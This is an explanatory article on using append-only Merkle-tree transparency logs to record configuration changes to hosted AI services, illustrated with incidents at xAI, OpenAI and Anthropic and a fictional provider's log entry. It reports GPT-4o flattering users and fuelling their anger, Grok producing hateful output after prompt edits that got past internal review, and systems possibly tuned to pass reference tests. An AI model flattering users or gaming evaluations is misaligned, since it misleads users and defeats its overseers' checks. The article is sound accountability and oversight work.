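# Append-only transparency logs for AI deployment configuration changes

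## What a configuration log is and how an append-only log works

A configuration log is an append-only, publicly checkable record of changes to a deployed AI system. *Binary Transparency*, Google's documentation for its Android logs, defines append-only to mean that nobody can delete, modify or retroactively insert content *undetectably*. The technique comes from web security, where browser makers began to rely on such logs in the mid-2010s. Several software companies now use them to record the programs they release. Their use for AI services is newer, and parts of the older design do not carry over.

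The configuration of an AI system is everything besides the user's input that determines how the system answers. It includes the model version, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), the safety classifiers that screen requests and answers, the thresholds at which those classifiers block something, the routing rules that determine which model handles a request, the tools the model can call, and various default settings. The provider, meaning the company that runs the service, can change any of these on its own servers without changing the product's name or interface.

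A model's configuration can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI lets developers call a model named `chat-latest`, which points to a recent ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company updated the snapshot behind that name on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. The word "latest" suggests that the model may change, but nothing in the names `gpt-6-sol` and `gpt-6-luna` does. On September 25, three days after releasing both models, OpenAI kept their names when it fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded their understanding of images, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

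The same model can also run under several configurations at once. Anthropic publishes the core system prompt of the Claude apps on its *System prompts* page and updates it periodically, but these updates do not apply to the API. For current models, it publishes one version, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

In all these cases the company disclosed something to the public, but on a web page that it can edit. A reader who returns in a year cannot check that the November notice still reads as it did in November. A configuration log is meant to make that check possible. Each entry is a signed record of one configuration or one change, and the log's structure exposes later tampering.

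### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a hundred gigabytes of model weights. The same input always gives the same output, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same output, so the hash can serve as a fingerprint of the file.

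A hash commitment uses the fingerprint to fix a statement without revealing it. The provider publishes the hash of its system prompt today. If it later gives the prompt to a reviewer, the reviewer hashes the text and compares the result with the published hash. But if the hidden value is a threshold between 0.00 and 1.00 in steps of 0.01, anyone can hash all 101 candidates and see which one matches. So the provider has to hash the value together with a long random string and give the reviewer both.

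A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. Anyone with the public key can check that a message is, byte for byte, what the holder of the private key signed, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key. Signatures are therefore also useful as evidence, because a party that has signed two contradictory statements cannot easily disown either.

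### A tree with eight entries

A Merkle tree fingerprints a log by hashing in pairs, which makes it possible to check one entry without downloading every entry. Hashing the whole log as a single file would require the full download. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the current specification for logs of website certificates, defines the version described here.

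Suppose a log holds eight entries, d0 to d7. The log operator, the party that runs the log, first hashes each entry separately:

H0 = HASH(0x00 || d0)

and likewise up to H7. The sign || joins two strings, and 0x00 is a single byte placed in front. The operator then hashes the results in pairs, with a different byte in front:

H01 = HASH(0x01 || H0 || H1)

and repeats this, level by level, until one hash remains. That last one is the root hash.

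```
                        root
                 /                \
            H0123                  H4567
           /     \                /     \
        H01       H23          H45       H67
       /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
      H0   H1   H2   H3      H4   H5   H6   H7
      |    |    |    |       |    |    |    |
      d0   d1   d2   d3      d4   d5   d6   d7
```

If someone alters d2, then H2, H23, H0123 and the root all change. Without the two different leading bytes, a cheat could join two neighbouring hashes from inside the tree and present the result as a log entry, and it would still pass verification.

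Most logs do not have a convenient number of entries. For n entries the rule is to take the largest power of two smaller than n, call it k, put the first k entries in the left branch and the rest in the right, and apply the same rule inside each branch:

MTH(D[0:n]) = HASH(0x01 || MTH(D[0:k]) || MTH(D[k:n]))

MTH stands for the Merkle tree hash of a list. With six entries, the left branch holds d0 to d3 and the right branch holds d4 and d5. The tree's shape depends only on the number of entries, so everyone who starts from the same list computes the same root.

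The operator signs the root hash together with the log's size at a given time. This signed statement, called a tree head or checkpoint, stays small however long the log grows. A sample in *tlog cosignature*, a specification for countersigning tree heads, covers 20,852,163 entries in a few lines of text that give the log's name, its size, the root hash and the signatures.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

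Suppose a customer has entry d5, which records an edit to the system prompt, and the tree head for size eight. To show that d5 is in the log, the operator sends an inclusion proof, which here consists of the hashes H4, H67 and H0123. The customer then checks the proof as follows.

1. Hash the entry itself: H5 = HASH(0x00 || d5).
2. Join it with the first hash received: H45 = HASH(0x01 || H4 || H5).
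3. Join that with the second: H4567 = HASH(0x01 || H45 || H67).
4. Join that with the third: HASH(0x01 || H0123 || H4567), and compare the result with the root in the signed tree head.

The entry's position determines the order of the hashes in each pair. Five is 101 in binary, and the bits are used from right to left, with a 1 putting the received hash on the left and a 0 putting it on the right. If the final hash matches the signed root, d5 is in the tree, because finding three hashes that lead from some other text to the same root would require breaking the hash function.

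Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) applied the same tree to the actions of AI agents and measured inclusion proofs of 448 bytes, or fourteen 32-byte hashes, at 10,000 entries. A provider that logged ten changes a day would take more than two and a half years to reach 10,000 entries, so proof size will not be the obstacle for a configuration log.

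### Proving that nobody rewrote the past

An inclusion proof covers only one tree head, so the operator also supplies a consistency proof to show that today's log still contains everything that was in last month's log.

Suppose a researcher saved the tree head when the log had six entries and its root was HASH(0x01 || H0123 || H45). The log now has eight entries and a new signed root. The operator sends H45, H67 and H0123, and the researcher uses them in two calculations.

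1. Rebuild the old root from H0123 and H45, and compare it with the saved one. A match establishes that these two hashes really do summarise the first six entries.
2. Rebuild the new root: join H45 and H67 to get H4567, join H0123 and H4567, and compare the result with the new tree head.

Both calculations use the same H0123 and H45, so the first six entries are the same in both logs and in the same order. If the operator had rewritten d2 in between, H0123 would have a new value. Sending the new value would make the first comparison fail, and sending the old value would make the second fail.

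Some proofs are shorter. For a proof from size four to size eight, the researcher needs only H4567, because the saved root is already H0123. Laurie and colleagues give an upper bound of ⌈log₂(n)⌉ + 1 hashes per proof.

All of this depends on someone other than the operator having kept the old tree head. If nobody did, the operator can alter a record, recompute every hash above it and sign the result, and the new tree will show no sign of the change. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide for people who build such logs, therefore recommends that clients store past tree heads themselves and that honest operators share theirs widely. Zhang concedes that the system has the same weakness and does not defend against a person with full control of the machine, who can stop the program, edit the stored records and rebuild the tree.

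### Who does what

In the eight-entry log example, the provider lowers a safety threshold, then writes, signs and submits an entry about the change. The log operator, which may be the provider or a separate organisation, appends the entry and publishes a new tree head.

A monitor downloads every entry, recomputes the root from the full list, and reads what the entries contain. A witness is an independent party that keeps the last tree head it signed, asks for a consistency proof from that head to the new one, and countersigns the new one only if the proof holds. It doesn't need to read the entries. Users can require countersignatures from several witnesses to guard against a split view, an attack in which the operator shows different histories to different people. A verifier is any person, organization, or device that checks a proof or draws a conclusion from the log, such as a user's phone,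 a business customer, a researcher, or a regulator.

One organisation can hold more than one of these roles, but some combinations defeat the log's purpose. If the provider runs the log and no outsider monitors it or keeps copies of its tree heads, the Merkle tree adds very little to an ordinary changelog.

### From certificates to software releases

The design came out of a failure of record-keeping. When a browser opens a secure website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a certain key belongs to that site. Browsers trusted several hundred companies, called certificate authorities, to issue these certificates, and any one of them could issue a certificate for any site.

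In the summer of 2011, intruders took over the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves certificates, including one for Google's domains on July 10. DigiNotar found 128 rogue certificates in a routine check on July 19 and revoked them, then found more over the next few days. The public did not learn of the breach until August 29. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), the interim report of the security firm that investigated, reports 531 fraudulent certificates. About 300,000 internet addresses had encountered the false Google certificate, more than 99% of them in Iran, and Prins concluded that the aim was to intercept private communications there.

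DigiNotar's own records did not contain the serial number of the Google certificate, and the investigators found traces of deleted log entries on some servers. Nobody, including DigiNotar, could therefore say how many false certificates were in circulation, and the company was bankrupt by September 20.

Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) specified in *Certificate Transparency*, published as RFC 6962. RFCs are the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish their protocols. Authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs that they do not control. Domain owners watch the logs for certificates they never ordered, and browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging. RFC 9162 replaced RFC 6962 in December 2021. It keeps the tree and both proofs, but lets each log choose its hash function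 from a registry instead of requiring SHA-256, and it adds step-by-step algorithms for verifying the proofs.

Nothing in the tree is specific to certificates. *Certificate Transparency*, Laurie's 2014 article for practitioners, already listed binary transparency as a further use, meaning a public log of the programs that people download. Such a log makes it much harder for a company to secretly give one target a special version, because every version that people accept has to be visible to everyone. It does not stop the company from releasing a harmful program.

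The Go programming language's checksum database, for example, logs the hashes of published modules, and users check their downloads against that log, as Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains. Google has since extended its own logging from the system images of Pixel phones to its production Android apps released after May 1, 2026. It did so because, according to Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, a signature shows where a program came from, but not that the company meant to release it. An insider or a thief with the signing key can produce a validly signed file. With a log, as transparency.dev points out, the thief must also record the release in public, where the real producer can see it.

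Transparency logs have begun to extend to AI models. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) proposes that publishers of open models sign their files and record the signatures in the log of Sigstore, an existing service for open-source software. Anyone who downloads a model can then check that it is the same version everyone else gets.

### What is different about AI configuration

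That last check works because the person has the model. Similarly, a browser receives the certificate and a phone receives the app, so each can hash what it received and look for the hash in a log. The user of a hosted AI service receives only an answer. The model weights, system prompt and classifiers stay on the provider's servers, so the user can't hash them.

Configurations also change part by part, whereas a certificate's text stays fixed once issued. A provider may replace the prompt on Monday and a routing rule on Wednesday. A verifier usually wants to know which configuration is in force now, which is hard to determine from a chronological list. The usual remedy is a verifiable map, which is an authenticated lookup table.

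Websites already show their certificates to every visitor, so publishing them in a log reveals little. An AI provider may have good reasons to keep some of its configuration secret, such as the exact threshold of a classifier that screens for weapons questions, and less legitimate reasons to hide other parts. The provider can log a hash commitment instead of the content, but a monitor can then see only that something changed and when, not what changed.

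Another difference, which gets less attention but may matter more, is that a monitor of a configuration log can read every entry and have no independent list to compare them with. Certificate Transparency and binary transparency work because somebody has such a list and wants to find discrepancies. A domain's owner knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognise a false one, and a software company knows what it meant to release. For an AI service, only the provider has the full list of configuration changes, and the provider is the party that outsiders want to check.

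Hardware can help show that the software running matches a log entry. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that isolates a running program, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter it. When the program starts, the hardware hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The signed report is called an attestation. A verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with an expected value, which could come from a log entry. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines attestations with transparency logs in this way to trace a model from its training data to its deployment. The design assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and it does not address physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through such things as timing. An attestation also covers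 only the software that the hardware hashed, so it does not verify a system prompt that arrives later from a database outside the protected environment.

### What the structure leaves open

Without such a link to the running system, a log shows what the provider recorded and in what order, and that nobody has rewritten it since. Suppose entry d6 gives a safety threshold of 0.80 while the servers run at 0.60. Every hash is still correct, the inclusion proof still verifies, and the witnesses still countersign, because none of them has examined the servers. Certificate Transparency has the same limit by design. Laurie describes a log that does not determine whether a certificate is correct, and Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that a certificate's presence in the log does not guarantee that it is a good one. The log does provide a signed, dated statement that outsiders can use as evidence against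 the provider if they ever find out what the servers were doing.

Omissions are harder to detect. If the provider changes a routing rule and doesn't submit the change, the log has eight entries instead of nine, with no gap in the numbering and no mismatched hash. Neither kind of proof will reveal the missing entry. Browsers deal with this for certificates by refusing unlogged ones, so an omission harms the authority and its customer. A user who receives an answer from an unlogged AI configuration sees an ordinary answer.

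## Unannounced changes to deployed AI systems

Several times in 2025 and 2026, users noticed that an AI service was answering strangely, complained in public, and only then learned from the company that it had changed something. The companies' later explanations are detailed enough to test the idea of a configuration log against real events, but outsiders could check only parts of them.

Most of the cases below are silent changes, meaning that they affected users' experience and the company did not disclose them with a named version and a date. This test comes from *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what AI providers tell the public about a model after its release.

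### Grok's system prompt, February to July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok. In February 2025, users who asked Grok 3 for its instructions found that one was to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation." The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out, and Euronews (2025) independently confirmed that the instruction was gone.

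Outsiders discovered this change because Grok repeated its system prompt when asked. Babuschkin said at the time, in a post he later deleted, that xAI left its prompts unprotected on purpose. Other providers do not have to do the same, and a model can misquote its prompt.

The next change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this stopped within a few hours, that someone deleted many of the replies, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. xAI eventually admitted, in a statement printed by VentureBeat, that the edit was unauthorized and had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. It did not publish the text of the edit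 or name the person responsible.

Whether a log would have caught these two edits depends on what creates the entry. If the person making the change had to write it, the February employee might have done so, but someone already evading review in May surely would not have. If the servers had rejected any prompt without a log entry, the May edit would have either failed or had its full text published at 3:15 a.m., giving reporters the wording that xAI left out of its statement a day later.

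xAI's public record of Grok's prompts misled people in July. The company had started publishing the prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after the May incident. Over the July 4 weekend, it edited them to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Two days later, the independent AI researcher Simon Willison guessed that the new public instructions were to blame, which was reasonable given the timing.

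xAI gave a different explanation late on July 11, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a change to code elsewhere in the system had added a set of old, deprecated instructions to what Grok received. They stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. One of the lines it blamed told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”*, a page collecting his blog posts on the subject, he notes that this text appears nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published.

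A configuration log fed from the same prompt files would also have missed the July change. To show it, the log has to record the complete text that reaches the model after all the code has run. Such a log would have had an entry late on July 7 containing the old lines.

Even with a perfect log entry, people could still have disputed the cause. Willison reports an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt edit at all, since one cannot push other companies' models that far. xAI identified the lines by varying the instructions in experiments, which outsiders could repeat only with the full prompt and access to the same model.

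### New weights under an old name: GPT-4o, April 2025

A new set of model weights is a very large file of numbers, so people can't read it as they can a prompt edit. OpenAI began sending users an updated version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the effect, and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. In less than a week, users went through four configurations under the same model name: the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a modified prompt, and the old weights again.

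OpenAI had some warning of the update's effect, because a few of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But its automated evaluations looked good, none of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update without an announcement because it expected the change to be subtle. It later conceded that this was an error and that its release notes had said too little about the changes.

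A log entry on April 24 would have shown that GPT-4o had changed since the previous day, because new weights have a new hash. After the rollback, the log would have shown the old hash again and recorded OpenAI's claim that it had restored the exact earlier model and not a similar one.

The same entry would not have revealed the flattery. OpenAI had the weights, the training records and the test results and still misjudged the update's effect, so no outsider could have predicted it from a 32-byte hash. The entry would have helped later, in a smaller way. A user who felt on Saturday that ChatGPT had become oddly admiring could have checked whether the model had changed that week, instead of wondering whether they had imagined the difference. OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year, so the question would have come up more than once.

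### Serving faults: Claude, August and September 2025

Faults in the infrastructure that runs a model are even harder for a log to capture, because nobody introduces them deliberately. In early 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote. In August 2025, faults in the infrastructure around the model did make Claude worse.

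Anthropic published a postmortem on September 17. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, traces the trouble to three overlapping bugs:

- From August 5, the routing system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a coming version that could take in a million tokens of text. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made it much worse, and about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong place.
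- On August 25, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips caused Thai or Chinese characters to turn up in English answers.
- At about the same time, new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration altogether. An older workaround had been masking the bug, and engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

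The routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during its worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic first published date ranges for two of the three bugs on September 9, 35 days after the routing error began. Its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

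The company was slow partly because its evaluations missed the damage. Willison's *Anthropic* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and that its privacy rules limit when engineers may read users' conversations. The company also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent infrastructure changes. When negative reports jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, nobody immediately connected the two.

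A log restricted to model versions and system prompts would have had no entries for the whole period. A broader log that also covered routing rules, server settings and the version of the serving software would have helped more, though not equally with each problem. The load-balancing change was deliberate, so it would have been logged, and a reader could have matched its date to the complaints. The TPU setting would have appeared as a new value, which helps only a reader who knows that the value is wrong. For the compiler bug, the log could at most have shown a new build of the software, with a note that it improved word selection. Anthropic would have believed that all these entries were accurate.

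### A default, a bug and a prompt line: Claude Code, spring 2026

The following spring, users again complained that Claude had got worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes, which also affected two related products. The changes are worth comparing because they came from one provider within seven weeks, yet a log would have treated each differently.

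On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium because long thinking had made the program appear frozen. Anthropic announced and explained the change in a dialog inside the product, but most users kept the new default and many found the tool less intelligent. The company reversed the change on April 7. A transparency log would have added a permanent record of the old and new values.

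The second change, on March 26, was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude lost track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests had missed it, so Anthropic would have signed, in good faith, a March 26 log entry describing a small efficiency gain affecting idle sessions. That entry would have been wrong for 15 days, and an outsider might have used it to rule out the true cause.

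The third was a line in the system prompt, which Anthropic added on April 16 to make a wordy new model more concise. It told Claude, among other things, to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. The company later removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. A log works best for exposing this kind of change, since programmers could have read the line on the first day and tested the tool with and without it.

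Anthropic notes that the three changes reached different groups of users on different schedules, so their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Its staff had trouble reproducing the caching bug, partly because two unrelated experiments were running, one of them internal only. Three dated log entries, each naming the affected models, would have given employees and customers fewer possible causes to investigate.

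### How much providers disclose

These cases are known because the effects were bad enough to notice and the companies chose to explain them, so they don't show how often providers make changes that no one notices. Abraham and Bucknall ask what an outsider can find out from public documents and ordinary API access.

The Silent Updates Scorecard consists of 29 questions on topics including version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, and whether published safety tests can be traced to the model on sale. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21, and a short separate set of questions covers seven hosts that run other companies' models. The scoring rules were set before scoring began, and a quoted passage supports each score. The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

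The individual answers are more informative than the totals. In the table, a snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and an alias is a name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time.

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
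| A documented way to pin one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to link an API response to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot currently behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The last row covers only the seven providers that also run a chatbot.

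GPT-5 illustrates the break between the upper and lower rows. OpenAI's safety report covers systems it calls `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while API customers can request `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. OpenAI doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced the report's results. Anthropic is the only provider that names the snapshot it tested, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest values across several internal versions. Even when a report names the exact snapshot, the model name in an API response is the provider's own statement, and no public mechanism lets customers check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind an answer are the ones that were tested.

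A single rater scored the providers. A co-author then audited whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so the study does not measure how closely two raters would agree. Small differences in the totals therefore mean little. OpenAI leads Cohere by one point, but Cohere leads by percentage, 62.9% to 62.2%, when the two chatbot questions that do not apply to it are excluded. Meta's API was partly behind a waitlist during the study, which limited what the rater could see. The scores of zero are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples to each one.

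The Scorecard also measures what providers disclose, not how often they change their systems. A provider with a low score may rarely change anything, but checking this would require repeated tests, which six of the nine providers restrict in their terms of service.

DeepSeek's customers have been able to call the alias `deepseek-chat` since May 2024, and over nineteen months the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. DeepSeek listed the releases publicly, so customers who followed its notes could keep up. But a researcher who wrote only "we tested deepseek-chat" in a paper left readers to work out from the date which release it was. A log that recorded every change in what an alias points to could identify the release directly.

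The model host Replicate already comes close to this in how it names deployments. It identifies each one by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available, which Abraham and Bucknall take as evidence that fixed identifiers are practical in production. But a customer who receives only answers must still trust Replicate that the hash belongs to the model that ran. Abraham and Bucknall's proposal includes a duty to log changes to prompts, classifiers and routing rules, which would have covered most of the incidents above.

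### Published prompts and their limits

Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude chat apps since August 2024, and xAI promised in May 2025 that the public would be able to review every change to Grok's. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies and found that the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published no system prompts for their leading systems.

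Publishing prompt changes is useful. Readers of Anthropic's page, for instance, could learn that on November 19, 2025, the company added a passage about how Claude should respond to rude users to the prompts of two existing models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, without changing the models' names.

Coverage is patchy, though. Anthropic's page omits the descriptions of Claude's tools and covers only the chat apps, so it would not have shown the line that caused trouble in Claude Code. Willison had to intercept Claude Code's prompt to read it in October 2025. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had updated other repositories that month but had not updated its prompt repository since November 18, 2025. xAI had edited Grok's prompts several times in July 2025 alone, so it seems more likely that the company had stopped publishing changes than that the prompts had stayed the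 same for ten months. By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat products (*55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*).

Anthropic can also rewrite the old prompts on its page. GitHub's dated edit history offers less protection than it appears to, because whoever makes an edit can set its date freely. Willison demonstrated this openly when he had Claude turn Anthropic's prompt page into a GitHub history with fake dates, so that he could browse the changes between models.

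Git, the software underneath GitHub, chains its records with hashes, so anyone who has kept a copy can detect a rewrite. xAI's prompt repository has about 500 copies in other users' accounts, so a crude attempt to alter its history would probably be noticed. But without tree heads signed by xAI and countersigned by witnesses, the company can dispute any copy that differs from its official repository.

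Preventing xAI from rewriting its prompt repository would not have helped in July 2025, because the lines it later blamed had never been there. Staff published prompts to the repository by hand. Willison suggested that it should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt, and a configuration log likewise needs to be connected to the deployment system.

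## Choosing what each log entry records

Someone has to decide what each entry in a configuration log contains before a deployment system can write to it. A log with too few fields misses changes that matter. For example, a log of only model versions and prompts would have missed all of Claude's serving faults in 2025. But publishing every field may help people who want to get around the safety filters.

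An invented case makes the choices concrete. Fernhill, a fictional provider, runs an assistant called Wren. A safety classifier gives each request a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be harmful, and Wren refuses any request that scores at or above a blocking threshold. Users complain that Wren refuses ordinary questions about medicines. On November 10, 2026, Fernhill therefore makes two changes to Wren's consumer app at once. It replaces version 41 of the system prompt with version 42, which adds the sentence "Answer routine questions about medicine doses directly." It also raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, so Wren now answers a request that scores 0.85. Here is the entry, with shortened, made-up hashes:

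```
{
  "service": "wren",
  "surface": "consumer-app",
  "number": 212,
  "previous": "sha256:b81f...",
  "starts": "2026-11-10T14:00:00Z",
  "model": {
    "name": "wren-3",
    "snapshot": "wren-3-2026-09-02",
    "digest": "sha256:4c07..."
  },
  "prompt": { "version": 42, "digest": "sha256:e95a..." },
  "classifiers": [
    { "name": "harm-screen", "version": "7", "threshold": "0.90" }
  ],
  "routing": "sha256:19d2...",
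  "tools": "sha256:a3be...",
  "defaults": { "reasoning_effort": "medium", "temperature": "0.7" },
  "build": "sha256:60fc...",
  "author_role": "safety engineering",
  "approver_role": "product safety lead",
  "reason": "Wren refused too many ordinary medicine questions",
  "changed": ["prompt", "classifiers/harm-screen/threshold"]
}
```

Entry 211 has prompt version 41 and a threshold of 0.80, with the same model, routing, tools, defaults and build.

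### What the fields are for

The `surface` field records where people reach a model, because the same model can behave differently from one place to another. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. They also found that Together AI hosts the open model gpt-oss-120b in the compressed MXFP4 format, while Groq, another host, does not disclose the precision it uses for the same weights. Fernhill should therefore compute the model digest from the weights as its servers load them, after any compression. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announces version 1.0 of a tool for signing and logging model files, provides a precedent for the digest field.

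The prompt digest covers a template because Wren's real prompt includes the date and the user's language, so its hash would differ for almost every conversation. The template has slots for such values, and `build`, a hash of the serving software and its settings, covers the code that fills them. But the template has to include everything this code adds, or an incident like Grok's in July 2025 won't appear in the log.

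The entry needs both the classifier's version and its threshold. Version 8 might give 0.95 to a request that version 7 scored at 0.85, and Wren would then refuse more requests even with the threshold still at 0.90. The `tools` hash covers tool descriptions as well as names, because the descriptions affect which tools the model calls.

It may seem excessive to list so many layers when outsiders can test how the system behaves. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a short proof that testing cannot replace the missing fields. A language model assigns a probability P(w) to each possible next word w. The serving software can adjust these probabilities before it picks a word:

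P′(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(λ · s(w))

Here s(w) is a score that the provider attaches to each word, and λ sets how strongly the scores count. For any other set of probabilities Q that uses only words P allows, setting s(w) = (1/λ) · log(Q(w)/P(w)) makes the exponential equal Q(w)/P(w), so P′ equals Q exactly. A provider could therefore reach Q by steering the old model or by training a new one, and nobody who sees only the answers could tell which it did.

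Camargo proposes a manifest with separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt, the retrieval system, any edits to the model's internal activations, any adjustment of word probabilities, and the sampler that picks the word. Wren's entry puts the last three under `build`, so a reader can tell that something in the serving layer changed but not which part. Camargo does not show that any large provider steers its models in secret.

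The fields that record who did what come from record-keeping inside companies. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model, prompts and settings were live that day, who approved them, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. The paper's design records approvals and waivers as separate events, and a strict version could require an approval before any deployment. A public log can name roles and leave employees' names in the internal record. Ojewale and colleagues warn that such logs should not become an excuse for surveillance of workers.

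Nobody outside Fernhill can verify the `reason` field. It still has some value, because it commits Fernhill to an explanation that later evidence may contradict.

### Which changes need an entry

Rules on AI often require disclosure of a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace them:

- **Capability:** a change moves benchmark scores past a set limit, significantly alters what the system refuses on a fixed set of safety tests, or introduces a dangerous capability. The provider then has to carry out a full re-evaluation.
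- **Drift:** the system's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a calibrated limit, for instance in how reliably they follow a required format. The provider then has to update its documentation.
- **Component:** the provider modifies a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, computing budget or tokenizer (the program that splits text into units for the model). The provider then has to log the change within a fixed period.

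They offer their numerical limits only as illustrations, and leave open which behaviours matter enough to measure.

The component trigger is the most useful for a configuration log because it applies without any measurement. Test results would have been a poor way to decide what to log in the incidents of 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's tests detected no problem with the prompt line that made Claude Code worse in April 2026, so a rule based on those tests would have left it out of the log. Abraham and Bucknall also concede that a provider could tune its system to the reference tests while its behaviour drifts in areas they don't cover. Both of Wren's changes meet the component trigger. The higher threshold may well meet the capability trigger too, since its purpose is to change what Wren refuses.

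Their list of components omits the model's weights, which the other two triggers cover, and the serving software. A log should record changes to both, because in 2025 new weights caused problems in GPT-4o and serving faults caused problems in Claude.

A log can also include too much. Ojewale and colleagues want enough detail to identify when a change in configuration plausibly accounts for a change in outcomes, but not a record of every low-level setting. It is hard to judge in advance which changes will matter. Anthropic's load-balancing change of August 29, 2025, for example, looked routine. The `build` hash is a compromise. Any edit to the serving software or its settings changes the hash and so requires an entry, but Fernhill does not have to describe each edit. As a result, the log will contain many entries in which only `build` has changed, and many readers will probably learn to skip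 them.

### The whole configuration or only the difference

Entry 212 gives Wren's whole configuration, although Fernhill changed only two parts of it. An entry with only the changes (prompt 41 to 42, threshold 0.80 to 0.90) would be shorter and easier to read. But a verifier who wanted to know which tools Wren had on November 10 would then have to find the last complete entry and apply every change since, and one mistaken entry would make the result wrong.

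Saving storage is not a good reason to log only differences. If a whole configuration, including prompt text, took up 20 kilobytes and Fernhill logged ten a day, a year of entries would take up 73 megabytes.

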